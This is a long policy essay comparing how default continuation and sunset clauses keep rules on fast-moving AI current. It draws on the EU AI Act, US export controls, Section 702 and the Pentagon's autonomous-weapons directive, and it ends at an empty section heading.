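# Default continuation versus default expiry in rules for fast-moving AI capabilities

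## What happens to a rule when nobody acts?

Every legal rule has a default, which is what happens to the rule if nobody with authority over it acts. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, would have expired on 21 November 2022 if the Department had done nothing. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and has no expiry date. *Article 112* instead sets deadlines for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to review the Act, which remains in force even if the Commission misses them.

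Defaults matter because acting is difficult. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules", since Congress can repeal a permanent law whenever it likes and can extend a temporary one. In Gersen's example, a permanent statute that raises military spending by 10 percent a year produces the same spending as a series of one-year statutes that each raise it by 10 percent. But a US statute normally needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, so supporters of the default outcome can preserve it by blocking a new statute at any one stage. In a First Congress debate over whether a tariff law should have an end date, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

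### Five defaults

Under *default continuation*, a rule stays in force until someone with authority revises or repeals it, even if the government has publicly abandoned it. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, was a Biden-era regulation on exports of advanced AI technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, never enforced it and announced its rescission in May 2025. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it in November 2026.

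Under *default expiry*, a rule ends on a fixed date unless someone with authority extends it. Lawyers call the provision that sets the date a sunset clause. The US ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994, had a sunset clause and ended ten years later, despite proposals to make it permanent. According to Gersen, an "overwhelming portion" of the legislation that Congress enacts limits its own duration.

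*Periodic reauthorization* is recurring default expiry, in which a rule or power lapses unless someone renews it at set intervals. Under the US Constitution, Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. National emergencies must be renewed every year. On 3 November 2026 the president signed the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), which extends for another year an emergency that dates from 14 November 1979. The notice is a few short paragraphs long, and its grounds are that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that work on agreements from 1981 continues. This is an *unchanged renewal*, an extension that moves the expiry date without changing the substance.

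A *review clause* requires an assessment of a rule by a certain date, but the rule does not change automatically if the assessment is late or finds fault. Article 112 of the AI Act is an example. A damning report might lead the Commission to propose an amendment, but it would not itself change the Act.

Under *tacit extension*, a power granted for a fixed term renews automatically unless a named body objects in time. The AI Act gives the Commission power to amend or supplement certain parts of the law for five years from 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 97*, that power renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes the extension at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end, so Parliament and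 the Council will have from roughly November 2028 to the start of May 2029 to read the report and object.

| Default | Who must act | By when | What is left if they do not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default continuation | Whoever wants the rule changed | No date | The rule, unchanged | AI Diffusion Rule, until November 2026 |
| Default expiry | Whoever wants to keep the rule | The expiry date | Nothing, unless another rule covers the same ground | 1994 assault weapons ban |
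| Periodic reauthorization | Whoever wants to keep the rule or power | Every renewal date | Nothing from that date on, however many earlier renewals succeeded | US national emergency over Iran |
| Review clause | The body with the duty to review | The review date | The rule, unchanged, and an overdue review | AI Act, Article 112 |
| Tacit extension | A named body that wants the power to end | The objection deadline, some months before the term ends | The power, for another full term | AI Act, Article 97 |

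Default continuation, a review clause and tacit extension all keep a rule or power in force if nobody acts, though they involve different amounts of paperwork. Inaction can end the rule only under default expiry or periodic reauthorization.

### The layers of a regime

A body of regulation rarely has a single default, because its layers can have different ones. The top layer is the *enabling law*, the statute that gives an agency or executive the power to make more detailed rules. The lower layers are the delegated power itself, the detailed rules officials make under it, the numerical thresholds in those rules, and the exemptions and licences that release particular people from them.

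The AI Act combines nearly all of these defaults. It continues indefinitely, subject to review. The Commission's power to adopt *delegated acts*, which amend or supplement parts of the law, is renewed by tacit extension. As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold continues by default until someone amends it.

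The Act's exemptions for products already on the market differ in whether and when they expire. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, has two adjacent provisions for such products. Most high-risk AI systems that predate the relevant duties are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of older systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text had only until 2 December 2026 to meet one of the Act's transparency duties.

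One layer of rules can also weaken an expiry date in another. In June 2026 the US Congress was about to let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapse. Intelligence agencies use this provision to collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad. *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (CBS News, 2026) attributed the lapse to inaction in Congress, which makes it a clear example of default expiry. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that collection would nonetheless continue after that day, because a federal court authorizes it once a year and the law allows each authorization to run its full course even if the law itself lapses in the meantime. Companies would still have a legal duty to hand over material, but some lawmakers worried that companies might challenge that duty in court and stop supplying intelligence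 while the case went on.

Under a similar arrangement in the AI Act, Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time, but Article 97 keeps existing delegated acts valid. The rules would then remain without the quick means of updating them, and changing them would probably require the full legislative procedure. Ending a power can therefore freeze the rules made under it, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually expect an expiry to do.

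### Lapsing restrictions and lapsing exemptions

A sunset clause can loosen or tighten the law, depending on what expires. The law loosens when a restriction expires, as federal law did when the assault weapons ban ended. If an exemption or suspension expires instead, the restriction applies again.

Inaction removed a restriction on weapons in 2004, but it can also restore a restriction when a suspension expires. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export controls on certain listed foreign entities to their affiliates. In November 2025 it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date to 10 January 2027. If nobody acts before then, exporters will face the stricter rule again.

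The default determines who has to act. When a restriction has an expiry date, its supporters must gather the votes or signatures to keep it, and when an exemption has one, that task falls to the people who benefit from the exemption. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act put companies in that position by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Companies that want a longer delay need another amending law, because otherwise the duties will apply from those dates.

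Expiry dates on government powers, such as the one on Section 702, constrain officials rather than the public. If the power lapses, the agencies lose some freedom and the people under surveillance gain some, so the change could be described as either tightening or loosening.

The legal effect of a lapse can also differ from its practical effect. *After the sunset*, an article on the residual effects of temporary legislation, argues that a law can keep influencing behaviour after it expires, contrary to the usual assumption. Some compliance never depended on enforcement, so it can continue after the end date. A company that built a testing procedure to satisfy a rule may well keep it once the rule is gone. It would be unwise to count on this where compliance is costly and competitors have stopped complying.

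### Outdated rules and gaps

Oversight can stop being current in two ways. An *outdated rule* is still in force, but its scope, definitions or thresholds no longer fit what the technology can do. A *gap* is a period when a rule or power has lapsed and nothing equivalent has replaced it.

American export controls on advanced chips show how a rule can become outdated without anyone changing it. The controls covered physical shipments but did not fully address the possibility that a company in a restricted country would rent time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem in a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), writing that advances in cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible to access advanced American computing capabilities remotely".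 The older controls remained in force throughout, but they covered a smaller share of the relevant activity.

A rule can also become outdated by covering too much. A training computation threshold that once covered only a handful of the most powerful models may later cover ordinary ones, while missing capable models that developers have learned to train with less computation.

Continuation tends to produce outdated rules, and expiry tends to produce gaps. But expiry can also leave outdated rules in place, because a legislature can renew a rule unchanged every year for decades without a gap. Gaps are easier to see coming. The expiry date is public, so lobbyists, officials and journalists can prepare for it, as they did with Section 702. There is no set date on which a rule becomes outdated, so someone has to notice that it has.

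How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on the pace of the technology, and AI changes a lot within one ordinary legislative cycle. Just under two years passed between the AI Act taking effect and its July 2026 amendments doing so. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. METR (2026) found that, in its original data, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow roughly elevenfold in two years and more than a hundredfold in the four years between the AI Act's main scheduled reviews. These multiples are only illustrative, because the past rate may not continue and METR warns that its confidence intervals are very wide and the trend is somewhat sensitive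 to the choice of tasks.

More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The measurement problem complicates any scheduled review, because reviewers have to establish how far the technology has moved before they can decide whether the rule still fits it.

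## What are the arguments for letting rules stand and for making them expire?

Legislators who write the first rules for a new technology know less about it than their successors will, so supporters of default expiry argue that the law should make those successors decide again. Supporters of default continuation answer that companies and officials plan around a rule, and that reopening it every few years undermines those plans.

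Two American law professors have argued the opposing positions in detail. Gersen favours a presumption for temporary laws where the risk is newly recognised, while Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, favours a presumption against them in most fields. Kysar relaxes hers for emergencies and experiments, and Gersen does not want every law to expire, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Much of their evidence comes from US tax and insurance law, and some of it may not apply to AI.

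### Early rules and later knowledge

Gersen's case for expiry is that it makes a legislature decide in stages, once when it passes a rule and again some years later, when it has more information. If the facts determine a correct answer, two decisions are more likely to reach it than one. Start-up investors similarly release money in rounds so that they can stop investing at each one. The benefit is small if the original decision was probably right, because a second vote then mainly gives opponents another chance to end the rule. It is also small if people disagree about values rather than facts.

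An AI rule usually involves questions of both fact and values. Whether a model can find serious software vulnerabilities is a factual question, and a legislature will probably know more about the answer in three years. How much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is a question of values, and waiting may not bring agreement any closer.

Permanent laws can change too, as Kysar points out. In 1993 Congress wrote into statute a ban on foreigners with HIV entering the United States, and in 2008 it amended the law to lift the ban, in line with a new scientific consensus about the health risks. But fifteen years is a long time to wait for a change to AI rules, because AI capabilities change within a year.

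Gersen's second argument is psychological. People tend to overestimate risks that are new, vivid or recent, and politicians often cannot resist the resulting pressure to act. A temporary law lets the alarm fade before the legislature makes a long-term commitment, though it does not correct the overestimate. Kysar replies that people also underreact to new hazards. They are attached to products they already use, so they experience regulation as a loss, and they give too little weight to future harm. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If early AI rules are too weak for reasons like these, an expiry date makes matters worse, because supporters would have to win a second vote after barely winning the first.

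Better information also helps only if legislators use it, and Gersen's own test case is discouraging. In theory, lobbyists who expect to face the same legislators again in a few years have a reason to be candid. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers told Congress that terrorism was a new kind of risk that they could not price, and they obtained a temporary federal backstop for their losses. They had spent years asking for a similar backstop for natural disasters, a fact the hearings did not emphasise. Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for this part of the theory. Congress did later reconsider the terms, renewing the programme with somewhat higher triggers and another expiry date. The case is relevant to AI because developers, like insurers, know much more about their business than the legislators they lobby.

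### Inertia and old delegations

Default continuation keeps a rule in force even when nobody would write it today. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, borrows an example from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. US rules require long-haul truckers to set out warning triangles near a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this, and when Frazier wrote, regulators had not yet approved the obvious substitute, warning lights on the truck itself.

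Jonathan Adler, a law professor, argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that an expiry date gives legislators a stronger reason to act than obsolescence does. Legislators can tolerate an outdated law, but they may act if the law would otherwise lapse. Adler suggested that this might explain why recent Congresses, which have passed little substantive legislation, still renewed farm programmes and the Export-Import Bank, the government's export credit agency.

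But a renewal may reveal very little about the rule itself. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the process and finds that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the rule expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. Legislators can therefore keep renewing a bad rule because the fallback is worse, or let a good one expire because a group able to block renewal likes the fallback.

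Kysar gives an example in which expiry leaves nearly everyone worse off. Suppose Congress has repealed the estate tax for 2010 only, and the earlier law exempted the first $1 million of an estate. A majority now wants a $3.5 million exemption, but would rather keep the full repeal than return to $1 million. If procedural obstacles stop every bill before 31 December, the exemption goes back to $1 million, the outcome the majority likes least. Under default continuation, the same deadlock would have left the repeal in place, which was the majority's second choice. When an AI rule expires, the fallback may be a statute that predates the technology, or no law at all. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Kysar cites, objected more generally that sunset clauses only make inertia favor the opponents of regulation.

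The argument for expiry is different when a law grants power. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, want Congress to reauthorize more of the statutes that give agencies broad authority. In *Richard Pierce Responds to "Delegation and Time"*, Adler described their concern as the lag between when a power is delegated and when it is used. An agency may apply an old statute to a problem that the legislators who passed it never considered, so no elected body has really decided that the agency should do this. In a reply, Pierce (2020) agreed and extended the concern to presidents, citing Donald Trump's use of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

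With fast-moving technology, drift and adaptation can be the same act. An agency that applies a ten-year-old statute to a new kind of AI model is keeping oversight current, but it is also using a power that nobody voted to give it for that purpose. Periodic reauthorization would let the legislature say whether it approves, if it has time. Kysar cites a 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio in which temporary legislation significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of committee chairs, and Congress has used expiry dates much more since then. Adler and Walker themselves concede that in some fields the costs of mandatory reauthorization may outweigh the benefits. The lapse of Section 702 suggests that Congress can miss a deadline even for a power that matters a great deal to the government.

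### Temporary rules as experiments

Expiry dates attract the least opposition when they are used for experimental rules. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, lists experimental legislation among the tools for keeping technology law up to date, citing work by the legal scholars Sofia Ranchordás and M. S. van 't Schip. An end date matters because, if a trial rule stays in force whatever the evaluation finds, nobody has to act on the findings, and the trial is hard to tell apart from an ordinary rule.

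People respond to a temporary rule differently from a permanent one, and Gersen describes two ways this can mislead a legislature deciding whether to extend it. Companies rush to collect a temporary benefit before it ends, which makes the policy look more effective than it would be if it lasted, so the legislature may extend a policy it should drop. If a temporary rule demands costly changes, companies may do as little as possible and wait for it to expire. The policy then looks less effective than it would be if it lasted, and the legislature may drop it when it should extend it.

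Suppose a two-year law required AI developers to build expensive incident-reporting systems. Developers who expected the law to lapse might build poor ones. The evaluation would then find few useful reports, and the legislature might end a duty that would have worked if companies had expected it to last. Gersen suggests using temporary laws mainly where the missing knowledge comes from sources outside the law, such as scientific research that proceeds with or without it. Tests of what AI models can do are largely of this kind. An expiry date is therefore better justified when it gives researchers time to measure capabilities than when it is meant to show how companies react to the rule.

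### Certainty, renewal costs and lobbying

Some policies work only if people expect them to last. Kysar's example is Social Security, the US public pension system, which would be useless for retirement planning if it might end in ten years. Repeated expiry in the tax code also makes it harder for businesses to plan. General Electric warned investors in its 2007 annual report that a valuable tax provision would expire at the end of 2008, although Congress had extended it all four times it had previously been due to expire. Congress often renewed the tax credit for research and development late and backdated the renewal, but no renewal ever covered the year from mid-1995 to mid-1996. A company that had kept records for that year in the hope of a backdated credit did not receive one.

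An AI developer deciding whether to hire a permanent testing team faces a similar problem. But a rule with no expiry date can also be unstable, as the EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties showed. With a known expiry date, companies at least know when a change might come, an advantage Kysar acknowledges. The trouble in the tax examples came mostly from last-minute and backdated renewals. A legislature could avoid these by deciding early, though Kysar doubts that Congress can.

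The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concluded that sunset laws work best when legislators might really let a rule lapse. But that possibility also discourages companies from investing in compliance. If everyone expects renewal, companies can plan, but the deadline puts little pressure on anyone to improve the rule.

Renewals also take political effort. Gersen separates the cost of passing a law from the cost of defending it afterwards. If we ignore the cost of defence, a temporary law that needs one renewal after *k* years is cheaper than a permanent one when

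*T* + δᵏ*R* < *P*

where *T* is the cost of passing the temporary law, *R* the cost of renewing it and *P* the cost of passing the permanent law. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a three-year law takes 70 percent as much effort to pass as a permanent one, and the same again to renew. The total is 0.70 + 0.857 × 0.70, or about 1.30, so the temporary law costs 30 percent more. The cost of defence can pull the other way, because opponents of a three-year law will often wait for it to lapse and not bother to seek repeal. Gersen concludes that neither form is cheaper in general. Where technology moves quickly, a permanent law will need amending anyway, so the second round of work may not be an extra cost at all.

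Kysar's most serious complaint is that temporary laws encourage lobbying, because the beneficiaries have to come back and pay again for each renewal. A temporary law might still attract less lobbying each time, since it is worth less to them. In Gersen's arithmetic, a law worth *v* a year forever has a present value of *v*/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ at 0.95, three years of the benefit are worth only about 14 percent of that. But a threat to let a law lapse is more credible than a threat to repeal it, since a lapse needs no votes. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when a staff member asked why certain tax breaks were not permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research credit permanent, Senate Republicans wrote back asking for an extension and improvements instead.

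These stories are about tax breaks, which are probably the worst case for expiry. Viswanathan (2007) argued in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* that legislators put end dates on tax breaks to get around budget limits while intending them to be permanent. Legislators do not usually have that motive with AI safety rules, but these rules have another weakness because the regulated companies may gain from a lapse. Those companies, and any group of legislators able to block a renewal, could demand weaker terms in exchange for letting the rule continue.

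The same leverage can also help a rule pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that sunset clauses affect whether opposing parties reach the compromises needed to enact a law. If opponents will accept an AI rule only because it ends in five years, no rule may pass without that end date.

Critics of expiry also expect most renewals to leave the rules unchanged. Kysar thinks that the same interest groups will gather at each deadline and that legislators will ignore better information when it is inconvenient. The cases Gersen collected are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring. But Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic sites when reauthorizing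 it in 1986. The Mercatus Center found that in several US states, most of the statutes and agencies that went through sunset review continued, many with modifications.

### Drafting a rule to last

A legislature might avoid the choice by writing rules that go out of date less easily. *Technology-neutral* drafting regulates what a technology does rather than how it works. Ojanen's standard example is an emissions trading system, which rewards companies for cutting carbon emissions without prescribing how they do it. The EU adopted the principle for telecommunications in 2002, and its framework has largely remained workable as the industry has changed.

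The AI Act is a harder test for technology-neutral rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI broadly and set duties according to how people use a system, such as in education or law enforcement. This approach was fairly neutral, but it had not considered general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The omission became obvious after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. France, Germany and Italy opposed special rules for such models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology. The final Act included the rules anyway, and Ojanen judges that it would have been severely outdated without them.

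The neutral rule went out of date before the legislature had adopted it. Its broad definition of AI held up well, but it also relied on the assumption that every system has an intended purpose, which failed. The drafters probably did not see this as an assumption about technology. A weakness of the added provisions is that their training computation threshold can also go out of date.

Technology-neutral drafting also moves decisions away from legislators. Under the AI Act, much of the work of deciding what a general phrase requires of an actual product falls to industry-led standards bodies and the Commission. Ojanen considers this flexible but democratically weak, and cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who prefers technology-specific laws because they become outdated. A sunset clause in such a law returns the question to elected legislators. Another option is to make laws easier to amend.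 *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) examines ways to do this, including procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster in the US Senate. Easier amendment reduces inertia directly, without putting the existing rule at risk.

### Sunset and sunrise clauses for AI

Frazier applies the case for expiry to AI. A legislature would pass an AI law for a trial period, state in advance the criteria for judging it, and vote on an extension after an evaluation. University centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators. Frazier concedes that this approach has often fallen short in practice, because evaluations omit critical information and temporary laws become permanent. Frazier also concedes that a vague sunset clause leaves companies guessing, but calls these "solvable problems". Clear criteria and outside evaluators would help, but neither gives legislators a reason to act on an unwelcome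 evaluation, which was the problem with the hiring credit.

Frazier also proposes *sunrise clauses*, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. California's privacy agency, for example, missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement of those rules. A sunrise clause might have required the agency to hire enough technical staff before the law took effect. The risk is that the law never starts if nobody acts. A government that disliked an AI law could block it by leaving the agency short of staff. A fixed latest start date would limit this risk, but the law would sometimes start before the regulator was ready.

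The Cicero Institute's *Regulatory Sunset* goes much further, calling for an expiry date on every state regulation and a review of how each has performed. Applied to AI, this would cover duties to test models for dangerous capabilities or to report serious incidents, and many people who accept expiry elsewhere would object. Ending such a duty too early could do more harm than keeping it too long. An obsolete testing duty wastes money until somebody repeals it, but if the duty lapses at the wrong moment, a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, and nobody could recall the copies. Liu and colleagues, whom Ojanen cites, warn that a temporary and reactive approach to AI regulation understates how severe the risks are and fails to address their causes.

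A duty that never lapses can become outdated. Lazarus (2009) argues that climate legislation needs flexibility because nobody is sure which regulatory approaches are wise, but that its basic mandate has to hold steady over the long term. For AI, that might mean a permanent duty to test dangerous models, with expiry dates on the thresholds and methods. But if the definition of a dangerous model expired and nobody replaced it, the duty would apply to nothing. The old definition would have to stay in force until a new one was ready, so that part of the rule would continue by default.

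### Evidence that would favour one side

Several of these disagreements are about facts, so the history of actual rules can help to settle them.

| Point in dispute | Would favour expiry | Would favour continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of new information | Deadlines bring changes to scope, definitions or thresholds that reflect what the technology can now do | Renewals move only the date, or permanent rules change just as promptly |
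| Effect of a lapse | A better rule follows quickly | The gap lasts, or officials fall back on powers that fit worse |
| Drift of delegated powers | Legislators narrow or redirect a power when they renew it | Legislators renew the power without debate, or lose it by accident |
| Investment in compliance | Companies comply with temporary rules as fully as with lasting ones | Companies delay or cut back as the date approaches |
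| Lobbying | Rules come through renewal no weaker than before | Each renewal costs supporters a concession |
| Technology-neutral drafting | Broadly worded rules miss new kinds of system | Broadly worded rules cover new systems without amendment |

A revision shortly before a deadline is weak evidence that the deadline prompted it, since officials might have made it anyway. Comparing the expiring rule with a permanent one in the same field over the same years is more informative, especially if the same officials were responsible for both. Even then, legislators tend to put expiry dates on their most contested rules, so the controversy rather than the date could explain a difference in outcomes.

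## Did a ten-year clock keep US policy on autonomous weapons up to date?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, should be an easy case for default expiry. Renewing it takes only the signature of the Deputy Secretary of Defense, so no legislator can block the renewal or demand concessions. Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012 and set it to expire after ten years, and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement in January 2023. If an expiry date cannot keep a rule current when renewal is this easy, it will probably do worse in a legislature.

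### What the directive requires

The directive is internal policy, not law. It binds the armed forces and the defence agencies, but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones. The directive sets standards for design and testing and adds an approval process for many of the weapons that can select their own targets, but it does not ban any weapon.

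The central definition has not changed since 2012. When the directive first came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A missile that searches an area and selects a ship with no further input is one example. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on the ship its operator chose, engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected.

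Both kinds must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. Other provisions make the requirement more specific. The 2012 version required tests to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off.

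Autonomous weapons also go through a senior review unless they are exempt. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They checked the design, test plans and a preliminary legal review the first time, and the test results, training and a full legal review the second time.

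The exemptions covered weapons that the Department considered familiar or low-risk. Semi-autonomous weapons needed no senior review. Neither did human-supervised weapons that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Weapons that used non-lethal force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack, were also exempt. For all other weapons, the Deputy Secretary could waive most of the review requirements, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

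### The date that passed

The final paragraph of the 2012 directive gave officials five years to reissue it, cancel it or certify that it was still current. If they did none of these, it would expire on 21 November 2022, five years after that deadline, and come off the Pentagon's website. Read literally, this means that certifying the directive by November 2017 would have prevented it from expiring.

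Officials amended the directive once in that period, on 8 May 2017, about six months before the five-year deadline. In its summary of this amendment, Change 1, the Department of Defense called the edits "administrative" and mentioned only organisational titles and references. But the paragraph on dates also changed, from a list of two items (the start date and the expiry condition) to an ordinary sentence beginning "This Directive is", which suggests that only the start date remained. If so, an edit that the department did not present as a policy change replaced default expiry with default continuation.

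The new version took effect on 25 January 2023, 65 days after the original expiry date. The Department seems to have treated the old directive as in force throughout. The 2023 header, for example, has the words "Reissues and Cancels" for the 2012 directive, and there would be little point in cancelling a rule that had already ended. This is only modest evidence, because the Department uses the same wording on other reissued documents.

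Even if Directive 3000.09 had really lapsed, separate directives on weapons purchasing and the law of war would still have required their own approvals and legal reviews. But the senior review would have ended, along with the requirement to design weapons to allow for human judgment. A programme manager with an autonomous weapon ready for approval in December 2022 could in theory have argued that no senior review applied, though there is no public sign that anyone tried.

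### What ten years changed in the text

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the policy came out when it did because the Department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and ten years had passed. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him as saying that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". An official who wanted to play down the policy's importance would have some reason to stress the paperwork, but Horowitz was in a position to know, and the dates are consistent with his explanation.

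The Department also cited advances in technology and changes in its own structure and the security environment as reasons for the update, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). These reasons explain the new directive's content better than its timing. The Department had split the acquisition and technology office, one of the three that approved weapons, in 2018, and had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. It incorporated both changes into the directive only when the ten years were up.

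The deadline therefore seems to have prompted the revision, but it also gave officials a reason to put off revising the text until then. The 2012 directive required the under secretary for policy to review guidance issued under it "as necessary", given the advance of technology, but set no date for doing so. The only amendment in ten years was the administrative one.

The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" in a briefing that Breaking Defense covered, and a comparison of the two texts mostly supports his description.

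| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further human input | The same | None |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Adds networked defence from another location, and defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
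| Modified weapons | Retesting after changes, and approval for uses outside the exemptions | New senior review if algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions differ substantially from those approved | Tighter |
| Claiming an exemption | No special record | Written record before development and again before fielding | Tighter |
| Standard for testing | Measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Measures will provide "sufficient confidence" | Looser on paper |
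| AI | No rules specific to AI | Five ethical principles, guidance on testing AI, and technology that relevant staff can audit and explain | Tighter |

Observers disagreed about the new directive's overall direction. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. Human Rights Watch saw shortcomings similar to the old directive's and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. The experts Breaking Defense interviewed stressed the practical additions, including a full-page flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the review. They saw no major new limits on development.

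These readings are compatible, because a clearer approval process can make it easier to field a weapon and harder to field a badly tested one. The wider exemption is the strongest evidence of loosening. Uncrewed vehicles are a growing part of military forces, and autonomous weapons that defend them no longer need senior review if a human supervises the weapons and the targets are equipment. But the rule on modified weapons closed an important loophole for AI, since a software update can change how a weapon behaves without any visible physical change.

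The review did not reconsider the directive's scope. The Department of Defense's new list of exclusions includes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This made explicit what the 2012 rules had implied, and confirmed that software for drafting target lists or attack plans was outside the senior review if it was not part of a weapon.

The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days after the original expiry date and eight weeks before the new directive took effect. The officials who wrote the 2023 text had little chance to consider what general-purpose language models might do in military planning. Under another ten-year cycle, they would not have had to look again until January 2033. A fixed date can make an office act, but this one was set by the day Carter signed the first version and had no connection to events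 in AI.

### How long Pentagon directives last now

Instruction 5025.01 sets the Pentagon's rules for keeping all such documents up to date. The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, issued a new version that took effect on 20 January 2026. Under that version, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), directives no longer expire. Offices "should" update or cancel them within ten years, and each quarter a central office, the Directives Division, sends out a list of documents that will fall due in the next 18 months.

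An overdue directive stays in force. Once it is more than twenty years old, the Directives Division evaluates it with the responsible office and the Department's lawyers. If they find the outdated policy harmful, the Division may recommend removing it from the website. For Directive 3000.09, that evaluation would come in 2043 at the earliest.

Some offices keep to the ten-year norm. The instruction itself replaced a version from August 2016, so the office that writes the rule met its own deadline about six months early. Other offices seem to follow the norm less closely. The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a policy memorandum from June 2026, lists fourteen of the Department's directives, instructions and manuals as references. Seven of them were more than ten years old at the time, and the oldest dated from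 2006. Officials had amended three of the seven since publication, but an amendment does not restart the ten years. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but it is hard to reconcile with offices treating the deadline as binding.

The instruction also requires each office to review its documents every year. Reviewers check that a policy agrees with the law and the current administration's positions, assigns responsibilities correctly, cites the right references and names the right organisations. The criteria don't cover changes in technology, so a directive on autonomous weapons could pass the review every year with an obsolete definition.

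Default expiry still applies to one kind of document, the *directive-type memorandum*, which officials use to issue policy quickly before writing it into a permanent directive or instruction. Under the current rules, a memorandum lasts two years, and before then the responsible official must add it to an existing document, convert it into a new one or cancel it. The short life makes sense because a memorandum can be issued with less consultation than a directive. Officials must consult every office with responsibilities under a directive, but for a memorandum they need only consult the Department's administrative director and inspector general and get a legal review.

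The June 2026 memorandum, which restricts the casualty figures that officials may cite as authoritative in public, lasts only one year. By the time it expires on 9 June 2027, officials must merge it into a public affairs instruction that dates from October 2008. The ten-year norm had not led anyone to replace that instruction in nearly eighteen years, but the memorandum's expiry date may now force officials to revisit it. An expiring supplement can prompt officials to update an old permanent rule without risking a gap in the rule itself.

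Even these memorandums do not always end on time. An office can request an extension if it offers a "compelling justification". The head of the Directives Division can approve the request alone but must send a proposed refusal to the administrative director, so approving a request takes less work than refusing it. When a memorandum reaches its end date without an extension, staff consult the lawyers and the responsible office, then propose cancelling and removing it.

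### The president's order of June 2026

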